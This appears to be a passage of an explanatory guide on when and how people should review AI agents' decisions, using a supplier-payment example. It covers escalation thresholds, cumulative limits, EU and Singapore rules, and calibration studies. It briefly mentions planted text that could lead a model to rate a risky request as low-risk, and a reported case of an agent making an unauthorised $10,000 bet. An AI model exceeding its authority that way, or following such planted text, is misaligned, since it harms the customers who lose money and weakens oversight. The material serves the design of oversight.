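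People made this semantically wrong decision. If each of three reviewers independently caught half of such errors, together they would catch 87.5%. But if all three share the same false belief about a field, they catch no more than one of them would. Using several checking models also helps less when they make the same mistakes.

Citibank noticed the error the next day, but recipients of more than $500 million refused to return the money. A federal judge in New York allowed them to keep it (Furman, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2021). That ruling was later overturned (Dickinson Law, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022). This case can't be used to calculate a catch rate for the six-eye procedure, because nobody has published how many errors it stopped on other days.

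### Evidence from outside the agent's run

One way to improve a review is to show the sources beside the decision. Jarmak cites a research review by Fok and Weld (2024), which found that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, unless the explanations help the person verify the answer. Jarmak therefore suggests asking what an explanation lets a reviewer check that was previously impossible or impractical.

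The studies of Magentic-UI only partly support this. Of the three summaries, the specification led to the highest catch rate, and participants valued the list of assumptions. But participants caught no additional errors with the improved interface, which made more evidence accessible. Several people who had accepted wrong answers in the earlier study said they did so because evidence was present.

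One likely explanation is that the evidence came from the agent's own run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Participants asked instead for information such as what the agent had failed to find and which sources it had not consulted. The comparison may also understate the value of the new interface, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves.

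In the pump case, showing the clerk the order, receipt and invoice side by side would probably make them more confident in the wrong payment, since all three agree. The clerk needs the debit memo, the current stock record or the warehouse's phone number instead. At Citibank, the missing evidence was the total about to leave the bank. A final screen with that figure would have shown more than a hundred times the interest due.

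### A judgement before the agent's answer

A reviewer who has not seen the agent's answer can't anchor on it. In an experiment Jarmak describes, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made 199 participants think before accepting an AI system's advice. Unlike explanations, these designs reduced overreliance, though they did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

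Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method for agents and add that it leaves a record of where the reviewer and the agent disagreed. The experiment did not involve an agent that takes many steps, so the size of the benefit for such agents is unknown.

In the payments example, the clerk would receive the documents, write down what the company owes and only then see the agent's $20,000. If the documents include the debit memo, the clerk should write zero and notice the conflict. If they don't, the clerk will also write $20,000, which will seem to confirm the agent's figure. The method keeps the agent's answer from influencing the clerk, but it doesn't help when evidence is missing.

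It is also expensive, because the clerk repeats part of the agent's work, and ten minutes may not be enough time. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless to get past the step. A company would be wise to reserve it for a few costly decisions and to compare the clerks' answers with the agent's, which would show whether the clerks had stopped trying.

### A specific question to test

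In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases (65%) where they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of the other 31. This is the strongest evidence here for any feature of a good review, but it is a correlation. Participants chose their own questions, so those who chose a good test may have understood the task better. Whether weaker reviewers would do as well with a question written by someone else is untested.

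Jarmak proposes asking reviewers a question that requires evidence instead of "Have you reviewed this?", which they can answer with a tick. For a large supplier payment, the question could be "Does the company still have the goods, and who confirmed that today?" The clerk has to contact the warehouse to answer it. The form should also state which answer stops the payment, since some participants in the programming study produced the evidence they needed and then misread it.

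Like a written rule, a fixed question covers only errors that somebody foresaw. If a database already holds the answer, the company should have software look it up instead of paying a clerk $10 to do it. Questions are most useful for facts that no system records, such as whether a repair crew came.

The company can allow for unforeseen errors by asking the clerk to name the most likely way this particular payment could be wrong, and then to check for that error. This is closer to what the successful programmers did, but it depends more on the clerk's skill.

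### The power to refuse

Jarmak argues that the person responsible for a decision must be able to reject it, ask for more evidence, narrow its scope or release it. Without these powers, they are accountable for a decision they can't control. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approval, and that companies should remove targets that reward the number of cases processed.

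These conditions are reasonable, but the support for them is mostly argument. None of the experiments described here varied the reviewer's authority or incentives. Citibank's checker and approver had a formal role in stopping bad payments, but they let this one through because they saw nothing wrong with it.

The Citibank case is better evidence about defaults than about how often reviewers catch errors. Money left the bank unless someone entered the right exception. A safer system would hold an unusual payment until a reviewer releases it, so a misunderstanding would cause a delay instead of a loss.

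The options a reviewer has also matter. Some users of Magentic-UI wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. With only those two options, a clerk may approve a slightly odd payment because rejecting a probably valid invoice seems excessive. A third option that holds the payment and sends a question to the warehouse would make it easier for the clerk to act on a doubt.

### Plans or single steps

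Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that people engage more with a plan. There are fewer plans to read, each one shows more of what the agent is trying to do, and the user can still change course without losing much work. But Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans were wrong. Users may have rejected many because they preferred another approach or had changed their minds, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors.

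Reviewers can also miss a bad execution when the plan looks good. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The participants who accepted Magentic-UI's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable made much the same mistake.

For supplier payments, reviewing the agent's plan and reviewing individual payments catch different errors. Suppose the agent plans to match the documents, search for returns and pay. A clerk would rightly approve that plan, but if a faulty server then returned an empty list, the agent would still pay for pumps that had been sent back. Someone would have to check that payment against the warehouse to catch the error. If the plan left out the search for returns, a clerk who noticed the gap could correct it once, before the agent applied the plan to hundreds of invoices.

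## Which decisions should always go to a person?

Suppose the agent is about to pay $20,000 for the returned pumps. The semantic check has read three matching documents and approves the payment with high confidence. The run looks normal, so its anomaly score is low, and one more payment with a matching purchase order barely changes the monthly shares. A company that escalated only doubtful or unusual payments would not escalate this one, so only a rule that a clerk must see every payment of this size would stop it.

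Such a rule uses facts known before the money is sent, such as the amount and the payee, so it works even if neither the agent nor the checking model detects a problem. It guarantees only that a person reviews the payment, and in the experiments described earlier, people caught from about 5% to 75% of the errors.

Ordinary code should apply the rule. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against leaving the risk rating to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because planted text could cause it to rate the request as low-risk. This can also go wrong without an attacker. In the pumps example, a model that approved the invoice because it looked routine would rate it as low-risk for the same reason. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the facts the rule uses. If it can edit a supplier's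 bank details, for example, the rule needs a log of those edits that the agent can't alter.

### Five criteria and a decision table

Published criteria overlap a good deal. Partnership on AI uses the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the agent's "affordances", meaning what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. For single decisions, five criteria cover most of these factors.

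**Size of loss** is what the company would lose through an error, which may differ from the amount on the invoice. A $50 payment to a company under sanctions could lead to a fine many times that size.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, an agent should ask a person before every action from which recovery would require a person or an outside process. Most supplier payments fall into that class once completed.

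A person should always review **decisions that affect someone's rights**, such as whether to give them a loan or a job. If an agent wrongly refuses, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who never agreed to the company's error rate. A rule that sends decisions to review only above a dollar limit would miss such cases.

First payments to a supplier and payments under a new kind of contract should always go to a person. The company's records contain few of them, so its measured error rates are a poor guide to how often they are wrong.

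The company should compare how long an error would take to surface with how long it has to undo the payment. An underpaid supplier will probably complain within weeks, but an overpaid one may not, and the error could stay hidden until the annual audit. If errors usually surface after a month and the money can be recovered for only a few days, a person has to review the payment before it is made.

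A decision that meets any one of the five criteria should go to a person. If the company averaged the criteria into one score, a very large payment to a familiar supplier could skip review because it looks safe on the other four.

Applied to the payments example, with an invented limit of $10,000 that separates the large payments from the small ones, the criteria give this table:

| What the agent wants to do | Deciding criterion | What a person does |
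|---|---|---|
| Pay $10,000 or more | Size of loss | Approves it before payment |
| Pay a new supplier, or a known one at a new bank account | Novelty, and money that is hard to recover | Confirms the account by phone, then approves |
| Pay an invoice that takes a supplier's running total over its limit | Size of loss, added up | Reviews the whole list before payment |
| Refuse to pay a self-employed person | Effect on a person's rights | Makes the decision and gives the reason |
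| Pay a small invoice for a service without a purchase order | Time until an error would surface | Can cancel during a two-day delay |
| Pay a small, matching invoice from a known supplier | None | Checks a random sample afterwards |

In the first row, a clerk reviews 200 payments a month. This costs $2,000 and, at the assumed catch rate of 50%, prevents about $20,000 in losses, so a fixed limit is easy to justify on cost alone. The fourth row can't be justified this way, because much of the harm never appears in the company's accounts.

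### When small payments add up

The 98 wrong small payments cost the company $39,200 a month, almost as much as the two wrong large ones, but each is under $10,000. Most are unrelated, and only a different method could find those. But when one mistake repeats, a limit on the running total can stop it.

Suppose a cleaning firm's contract for 60 offices has ended, but the firm keeps sending a $400 invoice for each office and the agent keeps paying. That costs the company $24,000 in a month, more than the pumps, though no single payment comes near the limit. The company then adds a cumulative limit: once the agent has paid a supplier $10,000 in small invoices within 30 days, a clerk has to check before it pays any more. The agent pays the first 25 invoices, and the 26th is held for the clerk. If the clerk realises that the contract has ended, the company loses $10,000 instead of $24,000.

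The clerk has to see all 26 invoices together, because the last one looks as normal as the first. After the review, the count can start again from zero. The EU's rules on contactless cards, in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, work similarly. Customers may skip the PIN for payments of up to €50 until their payments since the last PIN check total €150 or number five, depending on which limit the bank applies.

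A limit per calendar month would let the agent pay the firm $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 the next day. A limit over a rolling 30 days prevents this but misses slow losses. A wrong $400 invoice every week adds up to no more than $2,000 in any 30 days but $20,800 in a year, so the company also needs a yearly limit.

**The total for each recipient** has to cover all agents. If four agents pay invoices and each counts only its own payments, the cleaning firm could receive $40,000 before anyone reviews them. The total should also group payments by bank account, since one supplier may appear in the records under several codes.

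**By agent.** An error can also spread across suppliers. If the agent stops looking up returns and wrongly pays 60 different suppliers $400 each, no supplier's total stands out. A limit on the agent's total would not help much either. If small payments average $400, the agent normally makes about $180,000 of them per working day, and this error adds only about $1,100 a day. A daily limit of $225,000 does stop an agent that pays far more than usual. If the agent paid a whole day's invoices and then started to pay them all again, it would stop after $45,000 of duplicates instead of $180,000.

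A total for a narrower group is more sensitive. If the company totaled only payments to suppliers with a recent return, $24,000 would be much easier to notice.

Cumulative limits also stop legitimate payments. A busy supplier with many small invoices will reach $10,000 every month, and clerks will want to exempt it. AWS calls this kind of exemption a persistent trust grant: a reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it need no approval. AWS recommends tying each grant to specific parameters, keeping it revocable and excluding higher-risk operations. A grant to "always pay the cleaning firm" would have let all 60 invoices through, while one limited to $400 per office until the contract's end date would have expired in time.

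### Approval, delay and later review

These three methods differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. A payment that needs approval waits, while one that only has a delay goes out when the time is up. If the review comes after the payment, the money has already gone.

Approval suits decisions where a wrong payment costs much more than a late one. It needs a plan for absent reviewers. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe option, typically blocking the action. If the system instead let the payment through to keep work moving, approval would only delay a payment that nobody had reviewed, and the company would believe its safeguard was stronger than it is.

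A cancellable delay takes less staff time because most payments need no action. It suits supplier invoices, which often aren't due for weeks. The warehouse manager could receive a list of the payments due out on Thursday and recognise the pumps. A delay also allows time for late records to arrive. If the warehouse enters the debit memo a day after the agent's decision, a rule that looks for such memos can find it when the software repeats its checks just before release. If nobody reviews the pending payments and the software doesn't repeat its checks, the delay only makes the payments late.

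Later review is reasonable if the company can still undo the action, or if the supplier has agreed in advance to replace, repair or correct faulty goods, as under the US government's fast-pay procedure.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

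A company can therefore involve a person before the decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or rely on an exception and provide review afterwards. Having a clerk only click "approve" does not count as human involvement. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Article 22 sets no monetary threshold and does not list decisions, so the company has to judge for itself which effects are "similarly significant".

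The EU Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Otherwise, people would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

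The Court ruled on the status of the score, so the consultancy BCG is a little loose in describing the judgment as a finding that the lenders' human decisions were effectively automated. Either way, a company that sells an agent's risk scores can't assume it falls outside Article 22 merely because a customer's employee signs the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

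- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles don't generally specify which outputs a person must check. They require oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context, and leave the provider and the user to set the threshold for checking.

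The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control or asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. Separate checks are important because reviewers can share the same mistake. At Citibank, three people approved the same payment because they all held the same false belief about the software.

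These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither law requires a clerk to approve the pump payment. Paying suppliers is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the GDPR protects people, not companies. But a self-employed supplier is a person, and an agent's refusal to pay one might affect them significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. That is one reason for the fourth row of the table.

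### What Singapore's regulator expects

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* lists human oversight, testing and monitoring among these life-cycle controls.

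The guidelines leave the threshold to each institution, which should match its controls to its risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for closer scrutiny. Institutions must also keep an inventory of their AI uses and the people accountable for them. For the 2025 draft, Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) lists three measures of how much an AI use matters: the impact of a failure, the system's complexity (including its novelty) and how far the process relies on it instead of on people. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

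A more specific but voluntary framework already exists for agents. MAS, banks and technology companies published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR sits between an agent and the systems it acts on. According to Fintech News Singapore, it checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds before each action. It then approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed with a flag for monitoring. It also keeps a record that reveals tampering.

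Those four outcomes include approval before the action and something close to later review, but no timed delay. A bank could add one, since SAFR is a model for institutions to adapt and not regulatory guidance. Institutions also have to choose their own thresholds. MAS has since released open-source software that implements the framework, as Tan reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026).

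### The case against compulsory review

Agents now take on work too fast for hands-on oversight to be practical, according to FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026). How much this matters depends on how long the decision can wait. An invoice due in three weeks can wait a day for a clerk, but blocking a stolen card can't wait that long.

Review is also expensive. The opinion piece in The Business Times cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the language model 20–25%. This is a second-hand figure for one kind of agent, but it shows how easily review can use up the savings from automation.

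A person may also approve a decision without properly reviewing it. AWS warns that this happens when every action is sent to a person. BCG blames the organisation as much as the reviewer. Managers have efficiency targets that leave too little time for review, reviewers who object may face tedious paperwork to prove their point, and some companies may even require staff to accept the system's output. Under those conditions, requiring human review of more decisions could easily make each review worse.

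The most troubling objection is that review can shift blame to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility often lands on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A clerk who gets ten minutes and three matching documents will probably approve the pump payment. The clerk is then responsible for the error on paper, although it was the company that failed to connect its payment system to the debit memos.

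These are good reasons to keep the list short, but some reviews may be worth keeping even if they rarely catch anything. The same opinion piece accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene. Without one, it may be unclear who is responsible for a loss. In an example from Fortune (2026), an agent misreads an order to exchange $10,000 and loses the money in an unauthorised bet. Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that nobody currently has to repay the customer.

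However, their proposed remedy is a standard that would do for agents what escrow and insurance do for ordinary transactions, and it does not depend on a reviewer. If accountability only means that somebody pays for the damage, a company can arrange it without having a person approve each decision.

A person can be responsible for an agent's decisions without seeing every case. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, pointed out in a speech that a family office does not approve each trade its portfolio manager makes (Tan, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). He concluded that an agent should not have looser boundaries than an experienced manager. For most supplier payments, the responsible person could be the finance manager who sets the agent's limits.

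The argument for involving a person in every case is strongest when a decision affects someone's rights. Insurance can compensate an applicant for a wrongly refused loan, but someone with the authority to hear their objection, explain the refusal and change the decision still has to be available, even if nearly all refusals turn out to be correct.

If a company keeps a review for this reason, it shouldn't assume that the review stops many errors. It should record what the reviewer could see as well as who approved the decision. AWS recommends storing the full context of each request and logging the reviewer's identity, the times and the decision. If the company later discovered the error in the pump payment, such a record would show that the clerk never received the debit memo.

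## How is a review threshold calculated?

Some decisions go to a person whatever their scores. For the rest, the company can calculate a review threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### The cost of a review and the cost of an error

Start with a clerk who never makes a mistake. Let p be the probability that a payment is right, c the cost of reviewing it and L the loss if it goes out wrong. Escalating the payment costs c. Letting it go costs L with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p) × L on average. Escalation is cheaper when c < (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

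escalate when p < 1 − c / L

A review costs $10, so the company should escalate a small payment with $400 at stake when the probability that the payment is right is below 97.5%. For a large payment with $20,000 at stake, the threshold is 99.95%.

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. The rule is also a simple case of cost-sensitive classification, which sets a classifier's cut-off by how serious each kind of mistake is. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents and proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the estimates of p are accurate.

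The rule minimises average cost, so one loss of $20,000 counts the same as fifty losses of $400. A company that could not absorb a single large loss should review more decisions than the rule requires.

### A reviewer who misses errors

Real clerks miss errors and sometimes stop payments that were fine. Let e be the probability that the payment is wrong (so e = 1 − p) and k the clerk's catch rate. Without a review, the expected loss is e × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses L if the clerk misses the error, which happens with probability e × (1 − k). Let w be the share of correct payments that the clerk wrongly stops, and D the cost of each wrongful stop. A review pays when:

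e × k × L > c + (1 − e) × w × D

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. If wrongful stops are rare or cheap enough to ignore, the rule becomes e > c / (k × L). With a catch rate of 50%, a small payment is worth reviewing when its error probability is above 5%, because 10 / (0.5 × 400) = 0.05. For a large payment, the threshold is 0.1%.

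The company can now sort its payments, using the invented detector that catches 30% of errors in small payments and raises false alarms on 2% of correct ones:

| Payments | Error probability | Review pays above | Average loss prevented by a $10 review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 1% | 0.1% | $100 |
| Small, flagged | 13% | 5% | $26 |
| Small, not flagged | 0.7% | 5% | $1.44 |

A clerk should review every large payment, and small ones only when the detector flags them. Reviewing the 223 flagged payments costs $2,230 and prevents about $5,800 in losses. Reviewing all 9,800 small payments would cost $98,000 and prevent $19,600 in losses.

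The same formula gives a limit in dollars. If 1% of payments are wrong and an error loses the whole amount, a review is worth its cost for any payment above $2,000. The company's $10,000 limit is too high if it makes any payments between $2,000 and $10,000. For a flagged payment with a 13% error probability, the limit drops to about $154.

The catch rate used here is invented, and it matters more for small payments than for large ones. Reviewing large payments saves more than it costs even if the clerk catches only 5% of the errors. Reviewing flagged small payments costs more than it saves if the clerk catches less than about 19%, and Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% when its testers approved commands one by one.

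Wrongful stops matter more for small payments. Suppose the clerk stops 10% of correct payments and each stop costs $100 in phone calls and late fees. The threshold for small payments then almost doubles to 9.5%, and the threshold for large payments rises to 0.2%. A 10% rate is plausible because participants who judged a web agent's answers rejected 0% to 17% of the correct ones, depending on the summary they saw.

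*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper by a single author, gives a different formula for an imperfect reviewer. A review is worthwhile when the probability of being right is below 1 − r − c / L, where r is the risk that an error remains after the review. The two versions agree if r is calculated for the individual payment. For a small payment with an error probability of 5%, r is 2.5% and the threshold is 95%. But a company could easily use its average r, which would be 0.5% if clerks reviewed everything, and get a threshold of 97%. It would then review payments with an error probability of 4%, spending $10 on each to prevent an average loss of $8.

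The $10 covers the clerk's time but not the delay to other cases in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that delay to the cost of a review, which raises the threshold when reviewers are busy.

### Eight models and their thresholds

Companies often let the agent decide whether to act or ask, which requires it to estimate how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models from four families make this choice. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. The correct answers were recorded human decisions.

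Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included a simple statistical rule and its accuracy on cases of that kind. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

These thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, so it tended to act even when its prediction was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, had a threshold of 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, meaning the line fitted to their choices stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor design predicted the threshold. The prompts in this part of the study did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself, but a company that doesn't state its costs gets its model's default threshold.

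DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. They found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate and took that as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but individual estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The measure is indirect, so a model that avoided escalation for some other reason would also appear overconfident.

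Telling a model the costs helps some models more than others. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the correct threshold was 75%. The two models that received extra instructions matched the cost rule this often:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62% | 65% |
| Prompt states the cost of an error | 64% | 76% |
| Model reasons for longer | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

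Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked calculations that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model followed the rule almost perfectly, even on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The share fell to between 48% and 68% when an error cost only four times as much as an escalation, where the right choice depended most on the exact accuracy. The training had taught the model the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. That matters for a payments agent, because nobody can give it the exact probability that an invoice is right.

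Newer models may not need such training. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer that could check an AI-written draft by looking up lines of a company's financial statements. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model almost always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. This is close to the cost rule, although checking only some lines would sometimes have been better. Finding out the error rate is harder than applying the rule once the rate is known.

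### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if 95% of the payments it rates as 95% certain are correct. If it is overconfident by a fixed amount, the company is in effect using a lower threshold than it intended.

Small biases matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose the company escalates large payments that the agent rates below 99.9%, which is the correct threshold for a clerk who catches half of the errors. Each large payment has a 99% chance of being right, but the agent rates it at 100%, so none goes to a clerk. The company saves $2,000 a month in reviews but loses $20,000 that the clerk would have saved, so a bias of one percentage point costs it $18,000 a month.

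Measured biases are much larger than that. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked language models which of two answers people would prefer and how confident they were. GPT-4-turbo was right 72% of the time on one dataset, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points by running the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and lowering the confidence when the runs disagreed. These models are old, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

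A review threshold only helps if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that gives every payment 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 1% of them are wrong, but its confidence can't be used to choose which ones to review. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was only slightly more useful, with an AUROC of 0.55 for separating right judgements from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The five-run method raised the AUROC to 0.72.

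### Why the pump payment passes

The payment for the returned pumps is one of many with matching documents. Suppose there are 9,000 of these a month, the agent is 99% confident in each, and 90 turn out to be wrong. A threshold of 98% would escalate none of them, and a threshold of 99.5% would escalate all of them. No confidence threshold can separate the 90 from the rest, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated.

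The agent's estimate can't account for a debit memo the agent hasn't read, so the company should estimate the error probability from information outside the agent's run, such as past errors. Suppose the company checks old payments and finds that 8% of the small ones to suppliers with a return in the previous 60 days were wrong. That is above the 5% threshold, so a clerk should review every such payment, whatever confidence the agent reports. The 13% for an anomaly flag also comes from outside the agent's run, because it is the measured share of flags that were right.

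Such shares come from a limited number of cases, so by chance they could be lower than the true shares. If a mistake would be serious, the company may want a threshold that allows for this.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of the payments it approves automatically are wrong. It first needs a set of past payments that someone has marked as right or wrong. It then applies a proposed threshold to them, sets aside those that would have gone to a clerk, and counts the errors among the rest.

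If the true error rate were exactly 0.5%, how likely would it be to find so few errors? For n approved payments with k errors among them, the binomial distribution gives the answer:

probability = Σ C(n, i) × 0.005^i × 0.995^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i payments out of n. The threshold passes if this probability is 5% or less. Equivalently, the company can calculate the highest error rate that is still compatible with the count, known as the upper confidence bound, and compare it with the limit:

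| Approved payments checked | Errors | Observed error rate | Probability of so few errors at a true rate of 0.5% | Upper bound | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1,600 | 3 | 0.19% | 4.2% | 0.48% | Passes |
| 1,800 | 5 | 0.28% | 11.5% | 0.58% | Fails |

Both observed rates are well below 0.5%, but a true rate of 0.5% could too easily produce only five errors in 1,800 payments by chance. The company would need about 2,100 checked payments to pass with five errors. It would need 598 even with no errors, because a clean record does not prove that the error rate is zero.

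Jung and colleagues tested how much the safety margin matters. They set thresholds on 500 labelled cases and checked on other cases whether the judge's accepted answers agreed with people often enough. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. The target was 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers:

| How they set the threshold | Summaries: cases judged | Summaries: target met | Chatbot answers: cases judged | Chatbot answers: target met |
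|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed error rate without a margin | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Three models, upper confidence bound | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

Without the margin, the threshold failed about half the time, as expected from a rule that aims exactly at the limit. With the bound, it met the target in 91% of repetitions, in line with the chosen 90% confidence level, but in exchange the judges left about 40% of cases undecided. The last row also uses cheaper models before GPT-4, so the bound alone may not explain the whole difference.

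A guarantee may also show that the detector isn't good enough. In the payments example, 0.7% of the unflagged small payments are wrong, which exceeds a limit of 0.5%. To meet that limit, the detector would have to catch about half of the errors, instead of 30%, at the same false-alarm rate. The company could instead have clerks review more small payments, but each additional review would cost more than it saved. The extra reviews make sense only if the limit has another purpose, such as satisfying an auditor.

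### Trying several thresholds

A company normally tries several thresholds and chooses the one that escalates the fewest payments. This weakens the guarantee, because the more thresholds it tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck.

Jung and colleagues solve this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. They start with the strictest, loosen it step by step and keep the last one before the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full 5%. This works well if looser thresholds generally produce more errors.

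Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show that this isn't always true. In the systems they study, one model proposes an answer, a second scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. Raising the threshold can therefore change which answer the system releases, and the later answer may be worse. They use a stricter correction that does not depend on the order. If the company tested ten thresholds with equal weights, the best one would need a probability of 0.5% or less instead of 5%. The company could then have at most one error in 1,600, so three would no longer pass.

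Cho and Sun tested their method on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. As experts checked more answers, the share the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, which still left experts to handle three quarters of the questions. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after several high scores, either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

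### Conformal risk control

Another method, conformal risk control, limits the average risk instead of giving a 95% guarantee for one particular threshold. *CRC-Router* (2026) applies it to medical findings and limits the "wrong-accept risk", the probability that the system accepts a finding and the finding is wrong. The method relies on this risk never falling as the threshold loosens, which holds because a looser threshold can only add acceptances.

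The company counts the wrong payments in its labelled set that a threshold would have approved, adds 1, and divides by the number of labelled payments plus 1. The result must not exceed the limit. With 1,999 labelled payments and a limit of 0.5%, the company could accept up to 9 errors, since (9 + 1) / 2,000 = 0.5%. The binomial test would allow only 4 if the company approved all 1,999. The conformal limit is looser because it holds on average over many possible labelled sets. A company that draws a set with unusually few errors may choose a threshold that approves more wrong payments than the limit allows.

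The wrong-accept risk is also a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. If a company approves 10% of its payments automatically and 5% of those approvals are wrong, its wrong-accept risk is only 0.5%. A company that cares about the error rate among its approvals should use the binomial test, or at least report both figures.

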